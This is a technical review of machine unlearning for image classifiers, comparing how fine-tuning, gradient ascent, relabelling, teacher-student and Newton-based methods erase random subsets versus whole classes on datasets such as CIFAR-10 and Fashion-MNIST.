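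Scores differ greatly between images, which the average does not show. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training examples had scores of at least 0.3. The high-scoring examples were a mix of unusual, outlying and mislabelled images, while the low-scoring ones were much more typical. Scores were far lower on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vary little.

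Zhao and colleagues tested what this means for erasure. They sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by memorisation score and erased 3,000 at a time, taking those with the lowest, middling or highest scores. The original model classified all of them correctly. The retrained models did not:

| Erased images | Original | Retrained | Retrained model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 100% | 99.7% | 84.3% |
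| Middling scores | 100% | 73.6% | 83.0% |
| Highest scores | 100% | 23.4% | 83.0% |

Each erasure removed the same number of images, and the retrained models' test accuracies were within about 1.3 points of each other. But the accuracy a model should have on the erased images ranged from almost 100% to below 25%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that leaving the model alone might be acceptable for the least memorised images. For the most memorised, the untouched model's accuracy was more than 76 points too high. A random subset contains images of all these kinds, and the typical ones can outweigh the few for which erasure makes much difference.

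Low accuracy on erased images after retraining can mean two different things. If an erased image showed a dog mislabelled "cat", the retrained model is marked wrong for answering "dog", even though its answer has improved. If the image showed a rare kind of ship and was correctly labelled, the model has lost something useful. The memorisation score alone does not separate these cases, but *APEX* (2026) cites work that does. The loss can also extend beyond the erased image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,298 ImageNet test images whose classification depended strongly on a single memorised training image, usually one that looked similar. If unlearning is judged against retraining, erasing that training image should also make the model less reliable on the test image.

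Scores for single images do not add up to the effect of a batch. In the example of the twenty photographs of one ship, each photograph may have a low score because the other nineteen remain when it is removed. Removing all twenty could still leave the model unable to recognise that ship. The definition extends naturally to a batch if the second probability comes from models trained without the whole erased set:

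mem(A, D, D_e, i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f trained on D − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f trained on D \ D_e

By this measure, the Fashion-MNIST average is 0.03 for the random subset and 0.86 for class 0. If only one typical T-shirt is removed, the model can learn from 5,999 others in its place, but removing the whole class leaves none.

### Where the images of an erased class go

The retrained model has zero accuracy on an erased class, but it still has to give every T-shirt one of the remaining labels. It will tend to choose a label whose images look similar, such as "shirt". *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier research largely overlooked how a retrained model behaves on the erased images. A model can reach zero accuracy and still behave very differently from a retrained one. Schoepf and colleagues describe an unlearning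 method that raised the share of cats classified as ships from 0.3% to 11.4%, although dogs look much more like cats.

The retrained model may also be able to tell the erased class apart, even though it has no label for it. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features that a network computes from each image. The probe recognised erased classes from the features of models retrained without them, and did so better when those models were more accurate. A network that learns to distinguish shirts, coats and bags apparently learns shapes and textures that also distinguish T-shirts. This does not count as a failure of unlearning under the usual definition, because the retrained model is the reference. *Forgotten but Recognizable* sets a stricter goal, which is that the features of an erased class should look like those of a remaining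 class, and retraining does not achieve it.

### Erasing part of a class

Many unlearning methods push accuracy on the erased set as low as possible. Niu and colleagues accept this for a whole class, where the retrained model's accuracy is zero anyway, but show that it is the wrong aim for part of a class. When they erased 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the retrained ResNet-18 still classified about 87 of them correctly on average. They call these images "easy" and the other 13 or so "hard". To match the retrained model, an unlearned model should get only the hard images wrong, so pushing its accuracy to zero would add about 87 mistakes.

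Those mistakes could reveal the erasure. If a model recognises most new pictures of ships but misclassifies 100 particular ones, someone who tests it on those 100 could infer that they were removed. Schoepf and colleagues repeat a warning about this "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

Without retraining, the owner does not know which images are easy. If the erased part is small and random, the original model's accuracy on test images of the same class gives a reasonable estimate of how many easy images there should be. Niu and colleagues train a separate classifier to predict which images are hard, so that their unlearning method can leave the easy ones alone.

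The estimate fails when the erased part is a subclass, because its images differ from those that remain under the label. Schoepf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which contain the same pictures under 100 narrow labels and 20 broad ones. Erasing the rockets removes a whole class from CIFAR-100 but only part of a vehicle class from CIFAR-20. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 on the erased images:

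| Erased images | CIFAR-100: original | CIFAR-100: retrained | CIFAR-20: original | CIFAR-20: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 80.9% | 0% | 79.3% | 10.7% |
| Lamps | 70.5% | 0% | 72.7% | 23.0% |
| Babies | 72.5% | 0% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Sea | 85.9% | 0% | 96.3% | 91.5% |

After the sea is erased, the model should classify 0% of sea pictures correctly if the sea has its own label, but 91.5% if it shares one with other landscapes, as it does in CIFAR-20. A model that has learned from plains and mountains can still give most sea pictures the right shared label. Rockets share a label with tractors, tanks and lawnmowers, which help the model much less in classifying rockets. Pushing accuracy to zero in CIFAR-20 would therefore come fairly close to the target for rockets but miss it by more than 90 points for the sea.

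The images that stay under the broad label also need attention. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the retained set into images closely related to the erased ones, such as other members of the same broad class, and the rest. They point out that an average over the whole retained set can hide a drop in accuracy on the related images. If an update erased the rockets and made the model worse at recognising tractors, accuracy on the other 19 broad classes could keep the average high.

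Cheng and colleagues also defend low accuracy as an aim in itself. They write that the goal for privacy is often to match a retrained model, but that an owner removing offensive content or social biases may want the model to perform as badly as possible on the erased examples, regardless of how a retrained model would perform on them. They adopt this second aim, which corresponds roughly to the stricter sense of "unlearning" that Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish from "untraining".

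The distinction matters to someone who asks a face-recognition company to delete some of their photographs. Niu and colleagues erased 50 pictures of one celebrity from a dataset that contained others of the same person, and repeated this for ten celebrities. The retrained models still recognised the celebrity in 81% to 98% of the erased pictures, about 45 of the 50 on average. That is the correct result for a request to erase 50 photographs. Someone who wants the system to stop recognising their face would have to ask the company to remove every picture of them, which is a class erasure with a target accuracy of zero.

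## How do unlearning algorithms remove a batch?

Approximate unlearning algorithms adjust an ordinary trained model, whereas sharded retraining works only if the owner split the data before training. The main methods differ in which images they use and what they train the model to output for them.

Bui and colleagues tried several methods on their two Fashion-MNIST erasures, a random 80% of the images and the whole of class 0. These are the average accuracies over three runs of the small convolutional network, in per cent, from the 2026 version of their work, with the retrained model's as the target:

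| Method | Random 80%: erased | Retained | Test | Class 0: erased | Retained | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 85.4 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 81.3 |
| Original model | 88.9 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained set | 89.4 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 88.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the erased set | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 7.1 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| Descent and ascent together (GDiff) | 87.1 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 5.5 | 89.5 | 80.2 |
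| Penalty on the original answers (NPO) | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| Random relabelling | 88.3 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 9.8 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Relabelling by the original model (DELETE) | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 81.0 |
| Teacher and student (SCRUB) | 84.0 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 82.5 |

### Fine-tuning and gradient ascent

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training, but only on the retained set:

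w ← w − η ∇L(w; D_r)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Gradient ascent uses only the erased set and moves in the direction that increases its loss:

w ← w + η ∇L(w; D_e)

The two rules look like opposites, but they start in the same direction. Let n, n_e and n_r be the numbers of images in the full, erased and retained sets. The loss on the full set is a weighted average of the other two:

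L(w; D) = (n_r/n) L(w; D_r) + (n_e/n) L(w; D_e)

If training has reached a minimum w*, the gradient of the full loss is zero there, and so

∇L(w*; D_r) = −(n_e/n_r) ∇L(w*; D_e)

A fine-tuning step computed on the whole retained set is therefore a gradient-ascent step multiplied by n_e/n_r. This factor is 1/9 when erasing class 0 and 4 when erasing the random 80%.

After the first step, fine-tuning slows down as the loss on the retained set levels out. But gradient ascent has no maximum loss to reach, because the cross-entropy grows without bound as the correct label's probability p approaches zero. It can also speed up, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is p − 1, which grows in size from near 0 towards 1 as p falls.

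Five passes of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on class 0 by only 1.3 points, although the target was zero accuracy. On the random subset, fine-tuning raised accuracy by half a point, away from the target. Fine-tuning can erase a class under other settings, and Li and colleagues reached zero accuracy on an erased class of Lacuna-10, a set of face photographs with one person per class. But Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, measured 12.9% accuracy on an erased CIFAR-10 class after fine-tuning. Bui and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

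Fine-tuning is less effective at erasing a random subset than a whole class. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to erase 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the model still classified 97.0% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for a model retrained without them. The retained images of ships have the same label as an erased ship, so training on them does little to undo what the model memorised about the erased one.

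Gradient ascent has the opposite fault. When it was used to erase a random subset of Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell to about 64% on the erased, retained and test images, so it had damaged the model's ability to recognize clothing in general. When it was used to erase class 0, accuracy on that class fell to 7.1%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 89.9% to 72.7%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

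These figures also depend on the learning rate and the number of passes, because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the 2024 version of the experiment, Bui and colleagues reported 84.7% accuracy on the random subset after gradient ascent, compared with 64.3% in the later version. They do not explain the change, but a different learning rate is a plausible cause. When Li and colleagues tried gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the random subset was almost unchanged at 96.3%.

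Combining the two rules prevents much of the damage. GDiff minimises half the loss on retained images minus half the loss on erased ones. On class 0, it erased slightly more than gradient ascent and kept accuracy on the retained images at 89.5%. Kurmanji and colleagues tuned the balance between the two terms in a similar method, NegGrad+, and recommend it as a baseline. NPO, which penalises the model's original answers on the erased set, erased the class completely but left accuracy on the retained images at 75.4%.

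### Relabelling the erased images

Random relabelling gives each erased image a wrong label ỹ_i, chosen at random, and trains on the result:

w ← w − η ∇ (1/n_e) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), ỹ_i)

Unlike gradient ascent, training on wrong labels has a definite end point. If the wrong labels are equally likely and the model cannot memorise them individually, the loss is lowest when the model assigns them equal probability, which is 1/9 each in a ten-class problem. A retrained model instead favours the correct label for most images in a random subset, and the labels of similar classes for images of an erased class.

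On class 0, relabelling left the model with 9.8% accuracy on the erased images and only 69.6% on the retained ones, again with a standard deviation of 14 points. An erased T-shirt has a collar and sleeves like those of a retained shirt, so training the model to call it a bag or a sandal also disrupts its predictions on shirts. On the random subset, one pass of relabelling did little harm because it had little effect of any kind, changing accuracy by half a point.

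Relabelling a random subset can also make the model less accurate on that subset than retraining would. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023), Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues erased 50 random recordings from a model that detects epileptic seizures. The original model classified 98% of these recordings correctly, compared with 70% for a model retrained without them and 30% for the relabelled model.

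The choice of wrong label matters a great deal when erasing a class. DELETE takes its new labels from the original model, excluding the true one, so a T-shirt tends to be relabelled as a shirt. On class 0, its accuracies were all within 0.3 points of the retrained model's, and it took 0.9 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining. On the random subset, where even a sensible wrong label is the wrong target for most images, it fell short of the retrained model by about two points on the erased images and four on the retained ones.

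### Teachers and students

SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the original model as a "teacher" whose parameters stay fixed. A second model, the "student", starts as a copy and becomes the unlearned model. For each image, the distance

d(x; w) = KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

measures how far the student's answer has moved from the teacher's. Training minimises

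(a/n_r) Σ d(x; w) over D_r + (b/n_r) Σ ℓ(f_w(x), y) over D_r − (1/n_e) Σ d(x; w) over D_e

where a and b are weights that the owner chooses. On retained images, the student stays near the teacher and keeps a low ordinary loss. On erased images, it moves away. Kurmanji and colleagues found that training on all three terms together made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates:

1. One pass over the erased set increases the distance from the teacher.
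2. One pass over the retained set reduces the distance and the ordinary loss there.
3. After several such rounds, extra passes over the retained set repair any remaining damage.

SCRUB performed well in both Fashion-MNIST tests. It removed class 0 completely and scored about 1.5 points higher than the retrained model on the retained images. On the random subset, it scored about 1.5 points lower than the retrained model.

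The method pushes the error on erased images as high as it can, which suits erasing a whole class but may be too much for erasing a small part of one. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a rewinding step. They save the model after every pass and measure the final model's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the erased set. They then return to the saved model whose error on the erased set is closest to that held-out error. If the erased set is a whole class, the final model also gets nearly all the held-out images wrong, so no rewinding is necessary. If the erased set is 100 of a class's 5,000 images, the final model still recognises many new images of the class, and an earlier saved model may match the held-out error better. In four CIFAR-10 tests, two erasing a class and two erasing 100 images, rewinding changed the outcome once, in a test that erased 100 images.

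SCRUB has done less well in other studies. When Li and colleagues used it to erase 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, the model still classified 89.5% of them correctly, about eight points too high. Almudévar and Ortega used SCRUB to erase ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Test accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 48.9%, compared with 59.7% for retraining.

Chundawat and colleagues use two teachers. The "competent" teacher is the original model. The "incompetent" teacher is usually an untrained network with random parameters, so its answers carry no information about the images. For an image x, the loss is

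u · KL(incompetent ‖ student) + (1 − u) · KL(competent ‖ student)

with u = 1 if the image is in the erased set and u = 0 if it is in the retained set. The student trains for one pass over the erased set and 30% of the retained set. This gives the erased images a definite target, whereas SCRUB only moves them away from the original answers.

Copying an untrained network's answers for an erased class doesn't give the same result as retraining without that class. If those answers were random and evenly spread, the student would be right about 10% of the time in a ten-class problem, while a retrained model would never be right. The method left 4.2% accuracy on one erased CIFAR-10 class, although it reached zero on a CIFAR-100 class. Chundawat and colleagues argue that such remaining accuracy protects privacy, but it is a small error compared with a retrained model.

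For part of a class, the outcome depends on the similar images that remain. The student is trained to copy random answers for some ships and correct answers for others, and what it learns from the retained ships can carry over to the erased ones. On the 50 seizure recordings, the method reached 74%, close to retraining's 70%. Chundawat and colleagues also erased all of one person's motion-sensor recordings from a model that recognises activities such as walking. A retrained model still classified 99.1% of them correctly, because other people had performed the same activities. The incompetent-teacher method reached 94.2% and random relabelling 53.0%.

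Other researchers have had worse results with this method. Li and colleagues measured 73.6% accuracy on a random CIFAR-10 subset, which was more than seven points too low, and 82.7% on an erased Lacuna-10 class, where the target was zero. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the method forgot poorly and damaged the model, but they had to write their own version because no code was available. The method is hard to rank because accuracy on an erased class ranges from 0% to 83% across datasets and implementations.

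### Methods that work only on classes

UNSIR is designed to erase a class identified by its label. Li and colleagues describe it as learning patterns of noise that maximise the model's error on that class. One update uses the noise to damage what the model learned about the class, and another repairs the damage to what it learned about the other classes.

Chundawat et al. and Almudévar and Ortega both note that UNSIR cannot erase a random subset. Its noise represents a whole class, so if the owner wanted to remove 500 of 5,000 dogs, noise for the label "dog" would also damage recognition of the 4,500 that should stay.

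UNSIR can also reduce accuracy on the retained classes, even when the task is suitable. Chundawat and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on one erased CIFAR-10 class to zero but left accuracy on the retained classes at 71.1%, compared with 78.3% for retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, Almudévar and Ortega found that accuracy after UNSIR was nearly the same on the erased classes (46.3%) as on the retained ones (46.9%).

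Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding are also designed to erase whole classes. Boundary Shrink slightly changes each erased image to find a wrong label for it, then trains on that label. Boundary Expanding adds an output for an artificial "shadow" class and uses it to disperse the erased images into other categories. In Li and colleagues' Lacuna-10 test, both removed a class completely, in about 6 and 11 seconds, compared with 397 for retraining. Accuracy on the retained training images was about 96% for each, roughly four points below the retrained model's.

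### The Newton update

A gradient gives the direction of steepest descent but not the distance to the minimum, which is why fine-tuning needs many small steps. Newton's method estimates the distance from the curvature of the loss. Write Δ = w − w* for the change in the parameters. Near the original model, a second-order expansion of the loss on the retained set is

L(w* + Δ; D_r) ≈ L(w*; D_r) + g_rᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_rΔ

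where g_r is the gradient at w*, and H_r is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to Δ is g_r + H_rΔ. Setting it to zero gives the Newton update:

Δ = −H_r⁻¹g_r, so w = w* − H_r⁻¹g_r

If the loss is quadratic with a single minimum, one update produces exactly the retrained model. For other losses, the result is an approximation, and the owner can repeat the update.

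The share of erased points enters because the full loss is a weighted average. With g and H for the full training set, and g_e and H_e for the erased set,

g_r = (n/n_r)(g − (n_e/n) g_e)

H_r = (n/n_r)(H − (n_e/n) H_e)

The factor n/n_r cancels when H_r⁻¹ multiplies g_r. If the original model is at a minimum, g is also zero, which leaves

w = w* + (n_e/n) (H − (n_e/n) H_e)⁻¹ g_e

The share n_e/n appears twice. It scales the gradient of the erased set, and it determines how much curvature disappears with the erased images. The effect on curvature is negligible for one image in 60,000 but substantial for a large batch. Suppose there is one parameter and H and H_e both equal 1. A share of 0.1 then moves the parameter by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, times g_e, while a share of 0.8 moves it by 0.8/0.2, or 4, times g_e. Erasing eight times as many images moves the parameter 36 times as far for the same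 average gradient, so summing the effects of single erasures does not give the effect of erasing the batch.

For models with well-behaved losses, researchers have designed algorithms with proven bounds on this update. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes one that takes a single Newton step and then adds random noise to the parameters.

### Why the Hessian has no usable inverse

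The Hessian has an inverse only if the loss curves along every independent direction in parameter space. Its eigenvectors u_i are a set of perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues λ_i measure the curvature along them. In these terms the update is

Δ = −Σ (u_iᵀg_r / λ_i) u_i

A zero eigenvalue means division by zero, and a tiny one produces an enormous step.

Trained networks have many such flat directions. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so the loss is constant along that path. Bui and colleagues measured the Hessian of their Fashion-MNIST network and found many eigenvalues at or near zero, with the number at zero growing as training converged. In Llama-2 they also found negative eigenvalues, and the Newton update can move towards a higher loss in the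 corresponding directions.

The two common repairs are the pseudo-inverse and damping. The pseudo-inverse leaves out directions with exactly zero curvature but still divides by very small eigenvalues. Damping adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue by replacing H_r with H_r + γI, where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the curvature is 0.0001 and the gradient is 0.01, the pseudo-inverse gives a step of length 100. Damping with γ = 0.001, the default in the experiment, still gives a step of about 9.

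Both repairs failed on Fashion-MNIST. The last column of this table gives the length of the whole update, the square root of the sum of squared parameter changes, when the target was a class:

| Method | Random 80%: erased | Retained | Test | Class 0: erased | Retained | Test | Update length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 85.4 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 81.3 | – |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3,709 |
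| Newton, damping of 0.001 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 839 |
| CureNewton | 86.1 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 1.4 | 88.7 | 79.2 | 0.36 |
| CureNewton, stochastic | 85.9 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 0.38 |

The two naive variants reduced the network's accuracy to roughly that of guessing among ten classes. They would look successful if judged only on the erased images of class 0. Their update lengths also varied widely, with standard deviations of 3,365 and 743.

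### How CureNewton sets the damping

CureNewton, which the 2026 version of the work calls CuReNU, adds a cubic term to the expansion:

L(w*; D_r) + g_rᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_rΔ + (M/6)‖Δ‖³

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, and M limits how quickly the Hessian can change as the parameters change. If M is large enough, this expression is never below the true loss, however far the parameters move. Any update that lowers the expression below its starting value must then also lower the true loss. The plain quadratic expansion doesn't guarantee this, because it can fall far below its starting value at a distant point where the true loss is high.

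Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = −(H_r + (M/2)‖Δ‖ I)⁻¹ g_r

This is a damped Newton update with γ = M‖Δ‖/2. The damping depends on the length of the update, which nobody knows in advance, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Choose a trial length α, large enough that every eigenvalue of H_r + (Mα/2)I is positive.
2. Compute the update with damping γ = Mα/2.
3. If the update is longer than α, increase α, and if it is shorter, reduce α.
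4. Stop when the two lengths agree.

More damping always shortens the update, so at each stage of the search it is clear whether to raise or lower the damping. In a direction with zero curvature and a gradient of 0.01, M = 5 gives damping of about 0.16 and a step of about 0.063. Damping of 0.001 would give a step of 10.

Bui and colleagues used M = 5 on Fashion-MNIST, and CureNewton's update had a length of 0.36. By the same formula, this implies damping of about 0.9, some 900 times the damped variant's default of 0.001. The comparison therefore shows that 0.001 was a very poor value for this network, but it doesn't show that ordinary damping would fail if tuned.

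CureNewton requires choosing M instead of γ, and M is also unknown for a neural network. Bui and colleagues found similar results over a range of M values, so M seems easier to set than γ. They also advise keeping M large enough for the bound to hold, and mention a value of about 70 in a separate test on Fashion-MNIST. The main experiment used an M of 5, so the guarantee may not cover it. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee also assumes a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU units do not have.

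The full method is far too slow to replace retraining. CureNewton took 6,355 seconds on this network, compared with 61 for retraining. The network has only 20,728 parameters, but its Hessian has about 430 million entries. For ResNet-18, the Hessian would have about 125 trillion entries.

The stochastic version computes only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, so it never builds the full matrix. In each round it estimates the gradient from 128 retained images and the curvature from 64 others, takes five small steps to reduce the cubic expression, then updates the model. Twenty rounds took about 36 seconds. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* also avoids inverting the Hessian, using the conjugate gradient method to estimate H_r⁻¹g_r directly.

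Minimising the loss on the retained set can leave a model stuck near its starting point, as happened with fine-tuning. Bui and colleagues report that adding a small amount of gradient ascent on the erased set helps their algorithms move away from that point. This step is a practical aid and does not come from the Newton derivation.

Bui and colleagues compare methods across all three sets of images using a "Tug-of-War" score. For each set, they take one minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, then multiply the three results. Stochastic CureNewton scored 0.98 when erasing the random subset and 0.99 when erasing the class, while SCRUB scored 0.94 and 0.97. DELETE also scored 0.99 on the class but only 0.85 on the random subset. The untouched model scored 0.92 on the random subset, higher than DELETE, NPO, gradient ascent and fine-tuning.

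### Why a class moves the parameters further

At a minimum of the full loss, the gradients of all the training images sum to zero. A random subset resembles the full training set, so its gradients nearly cancel, and so do those of the remaining images. The gradients of images from a single class point in related directions, so after that class is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel.

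The effect is easiest to see in a single parameter, the constant b_0 that the network adds to the score for class 0. The derivative of an image's loss with respect to b_0 is p_0 − 1 if the image belongs to class 0 and p_0 otherwise. If the original model gives images of class 0 an average p_0 of 0.8, their average derivative is −0.2. Because the derivatives sum to zero over all the images, the average over the other nine classes must be 0.2/9, or about 0.022. Once class 0 is removed, only these positive derivatives remain, so gradient descent lowers b_0.

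After a random erasure, both kinds of image remain in nearly their original proportions. If the derivative varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, its average over the remaining images is typically about 0.001 from zero, even when 80% of the data is erased. By this calculation, erasing the class moves the average almost 20 times as far from zero while removing one-eighth as many images.

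The push also continues throughout training, because p_0 shrinks as b_0 falls but never reaches zero. Lowering b_0 further always reduces the loss on the retained images slightly, so the parameters keep moving until training ends or some other constraint stops them. A quadratic expansion around w* is accurate only near w*, and Bui and colleagues give erasing an entire class as an example of a change that can move the parameters outside that region. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that several earlier methods perform poorly because they also assume the retrained model lies close to the original.

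The update lengths in the table cannot be used to test this difference between the tasks, because the 2026 paper assigns them to the class, while the 2024 version gives the same four figures in its discussion of the random subset. Better evidence comes from an experiment that erased one Fashion-MNIST class in repeated rounds. Bui and colleagues first reported that CureNewton's updates became shorter from round to round and then suddenly longer in the last one, when the class disappeared. In the 2026 version, with 60 rounds, they found that the lengths fell until about round 50 and then rose. If the rounds were of equal size, each removed 100 images, so what changed was how much of the class was left, and batch size cannot explain the rise.

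### Two methods from 2026

Li and colleagues designed their method, GSUO, to treat the two tasks differently. For a random subset, it first sorts the erased images by the original model's confidence. The target for a confident prediction is a mixture:

target = c × original probabilities + (1 − c) × equal probabilities

If c is 0.8 and the original model gave "ship" a probability of 0.99, the new target is about 0.81, so the model should still predict "ship" but with less certainty. For an image with low confidence, the target is the typical prediction for the most similar other class. These targets roughly imitate what retraining does to typical and unusual images. A second stage fine-tunes the model on the retained set.

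On 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, GSUO ended with 82.3% accuracy after 7 seconds, while retraining ended with 81.2% after 230 seconds. GSUO did worse on CIFAR-100, where a VGG-16 network classified 62.9% of the erased images correctly, compared with 58.7% after retraining, but its accuracy on the retained training images fell to 87.0%, more than 12 points below the retrained model's.

To erase a class, GSUO first scatters the class's images in the network's feature space and moves their centre towards the retained classes. It then lowers the loss on retained images and raises it on erased ones. On Lacuna-10, accuracy fell to zero on the erased class and was 89.1% on test images of the other classes. Li and colleagues count the 89.1% as a success because it is high, but the retrained model reached only 82.7%, so the unlearned model does not match it.

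Without the first stage, accuracy on the random subset was 99.5%, so the algorithm had removed almost none of it. Accuracy on the class was still zero, and test accuracy on the other classes was only about one point lower than with the first stage. Descent on the retained set and ascent on the erased set were enough to remove the class, but fine-tuning alone could not remove the random subset.

Almudévar and Ortega leave the original parameters unchanged and insert a small linear layer just before the network's final classification step. They train this layer to preserve the features of retained images and to move those of erased images towards the average of the whole dataset. This works well for erasing whole classes. Erasing one CIFAR-10 class reduced its test accuracy to 1.9%, with 93.5% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 0% and 94.1% for retraining. With five CIFAR-100 classes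 erased, the figures were 0.2% and 73.4%, close to the 1.1% and 74.4% of retraining.

The results for a random 10% of the data are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained images stayed at 100%, but a membership inference attack was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the original model and 54.2% for the retrained one, so the method closed less than a tenth of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the attack did slightly better against the unlearned model than against the original. A linear layer can shift the representations of a whole class, such as T-shirts, when they are clustered together, but it has no simple way to move the representation of one ship image without also moving those of thousands of similar ships.

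Even when the batch is a whole class, the added layer protects only against people who can see the model's outputs but not its parameters. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that the original network still contains information about the erased images, so anyone with full access could recover it from the features before the new layer.

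## Which is harder to erase, a random subset or a whole class?

Researchers disagree about which is harder to erase. In a comparison of whole classes, subclasses and random subsets, He and colleagues consider random subsets the most challenging. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes class erasure as the stronger objective, because the model has to lose an entire category and keep all the others. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things, such as how far the model must change, how close a method gets to retraining, or how easily the method does damage.

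### The case that a random subset is harder

He and colleagues give two reasons. The points in a random subset have little connection with one another, and they are closely intertwined with the points that stay. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) makes a similar argument about a network's features. When a network is retrained without a class, that class's features tend to separate from those of the retained data. After a random erasure, the two groups overlap in meaning and in label, so the separation is weaker and an unlearning method has to create it.

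To erase one photograph of a ship, a method has to remove the extra confidence that came from training on that photograph without changing the model's answers on similar ships. To erase a whole class, a method can take a shortcut. If it sufficiently lowers the constant that the network adds to the score for "ship", the model will never answer "ship", and no retained image needs that answer. No single parameter has this effect on 5,000 randomly chosen images. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* warns that the usual accuracy figures cannot distinguish this kind of shortcut in the final layer from removing what the network learned about the class.

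The target is also harder to hit for a random subset. A method that erases a class too aggressively still ends at the target accuracy of zero, but on a random subset it can push accuracy below the target. When He and colleagues erased a random 1% of CIFAR-100, accuracy under several relabelling and teacher-student methods fell to the retrained model's level and then kept falling. The model's owner would have had to stop at the right moment without knowing when that was. Settings that suit one batch size also may not suit another. When He and colleagues changed the erased share from 10% to 1%, their own method stayed within about 2 points of the target on average over three datasets, while other methods missed it by more than 20 points.

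Schoepf and colleagues found a similar difference in tolerance between erasing a whole class and erasing part of one. Their method shrinks parameters that matter much more to the erased images than to the training set as a whole, and a threshold, α, sets how much more. When rockets had their own label, in CIFAR-100, values of α from about 10 to 80 worked well. When the same rockets were under the broader vehicle label of CIFAR-20, the range was about 5 to 25. The images were identical, so the narrower range must come from the change of labels and from the other vehicles that now share the rockets' label.

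The most direct evidence comes from Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, who tested several methods on random subsets and on the "truck" class of CIFAR-10. They measure failure by an average gap from the retrained model. It combines the differences in accuracy on retained, erased and test images with the difference in how many erased images a membership inference attack takes for images the model never trained on. These are the gaps for fine-tuning on the retained set, in percentage points:

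| Data and network | Random 10% | Random 50% | Truck class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.65 | 1.66 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.36 | 6.89 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.76 | 3.62 | – |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.56 | 7.80 | – |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 14.78 | 21.05 | – |

Every other method in the class test also came within 0.02 points of retraining. Khalil and colleagues conclude that erasing a class is relatively easy and that fine-tuning is enough, so they ran most of their experiments on random subsets.

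Only the first row compares the two tasks on the same data and network. It covers one class, and the difference is about 0.6 points. The gap in the last row is large because the transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, still classified 89% of the erased images correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 61% after retraining. This experiment doesn't show how well fine-tuning would erase a class from that network. The rows show that a larger random batch is harder to erase by fine-tuning, since the gap grew in all five settings when the share rose from 10% to 50%.

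### The case that a class is harder

The outputs have to change much more for a class. Bui and colleagues provide a comparison in which the two erased sets are the same size. They removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 in five rounds of 1,000, once taking all the images of class 5 and once taking images at random. The table gives average accuracies in per cent at the end. The scores are Tug-of-War scores calculated from those averages and the test accuracies, with 1 meaning a perfect match to retraining:

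| Method | Class: erased | Retained | Score | Random: erased | Retained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 85.9 | 1 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 1 |
| Original model | 96.6 | 84.6 | 0.03 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.1 | 89.7 | 0.08 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.6 | 25.3 | 0.18 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 0.21 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.14 | 41.6 | 41.5 | 0.18 |
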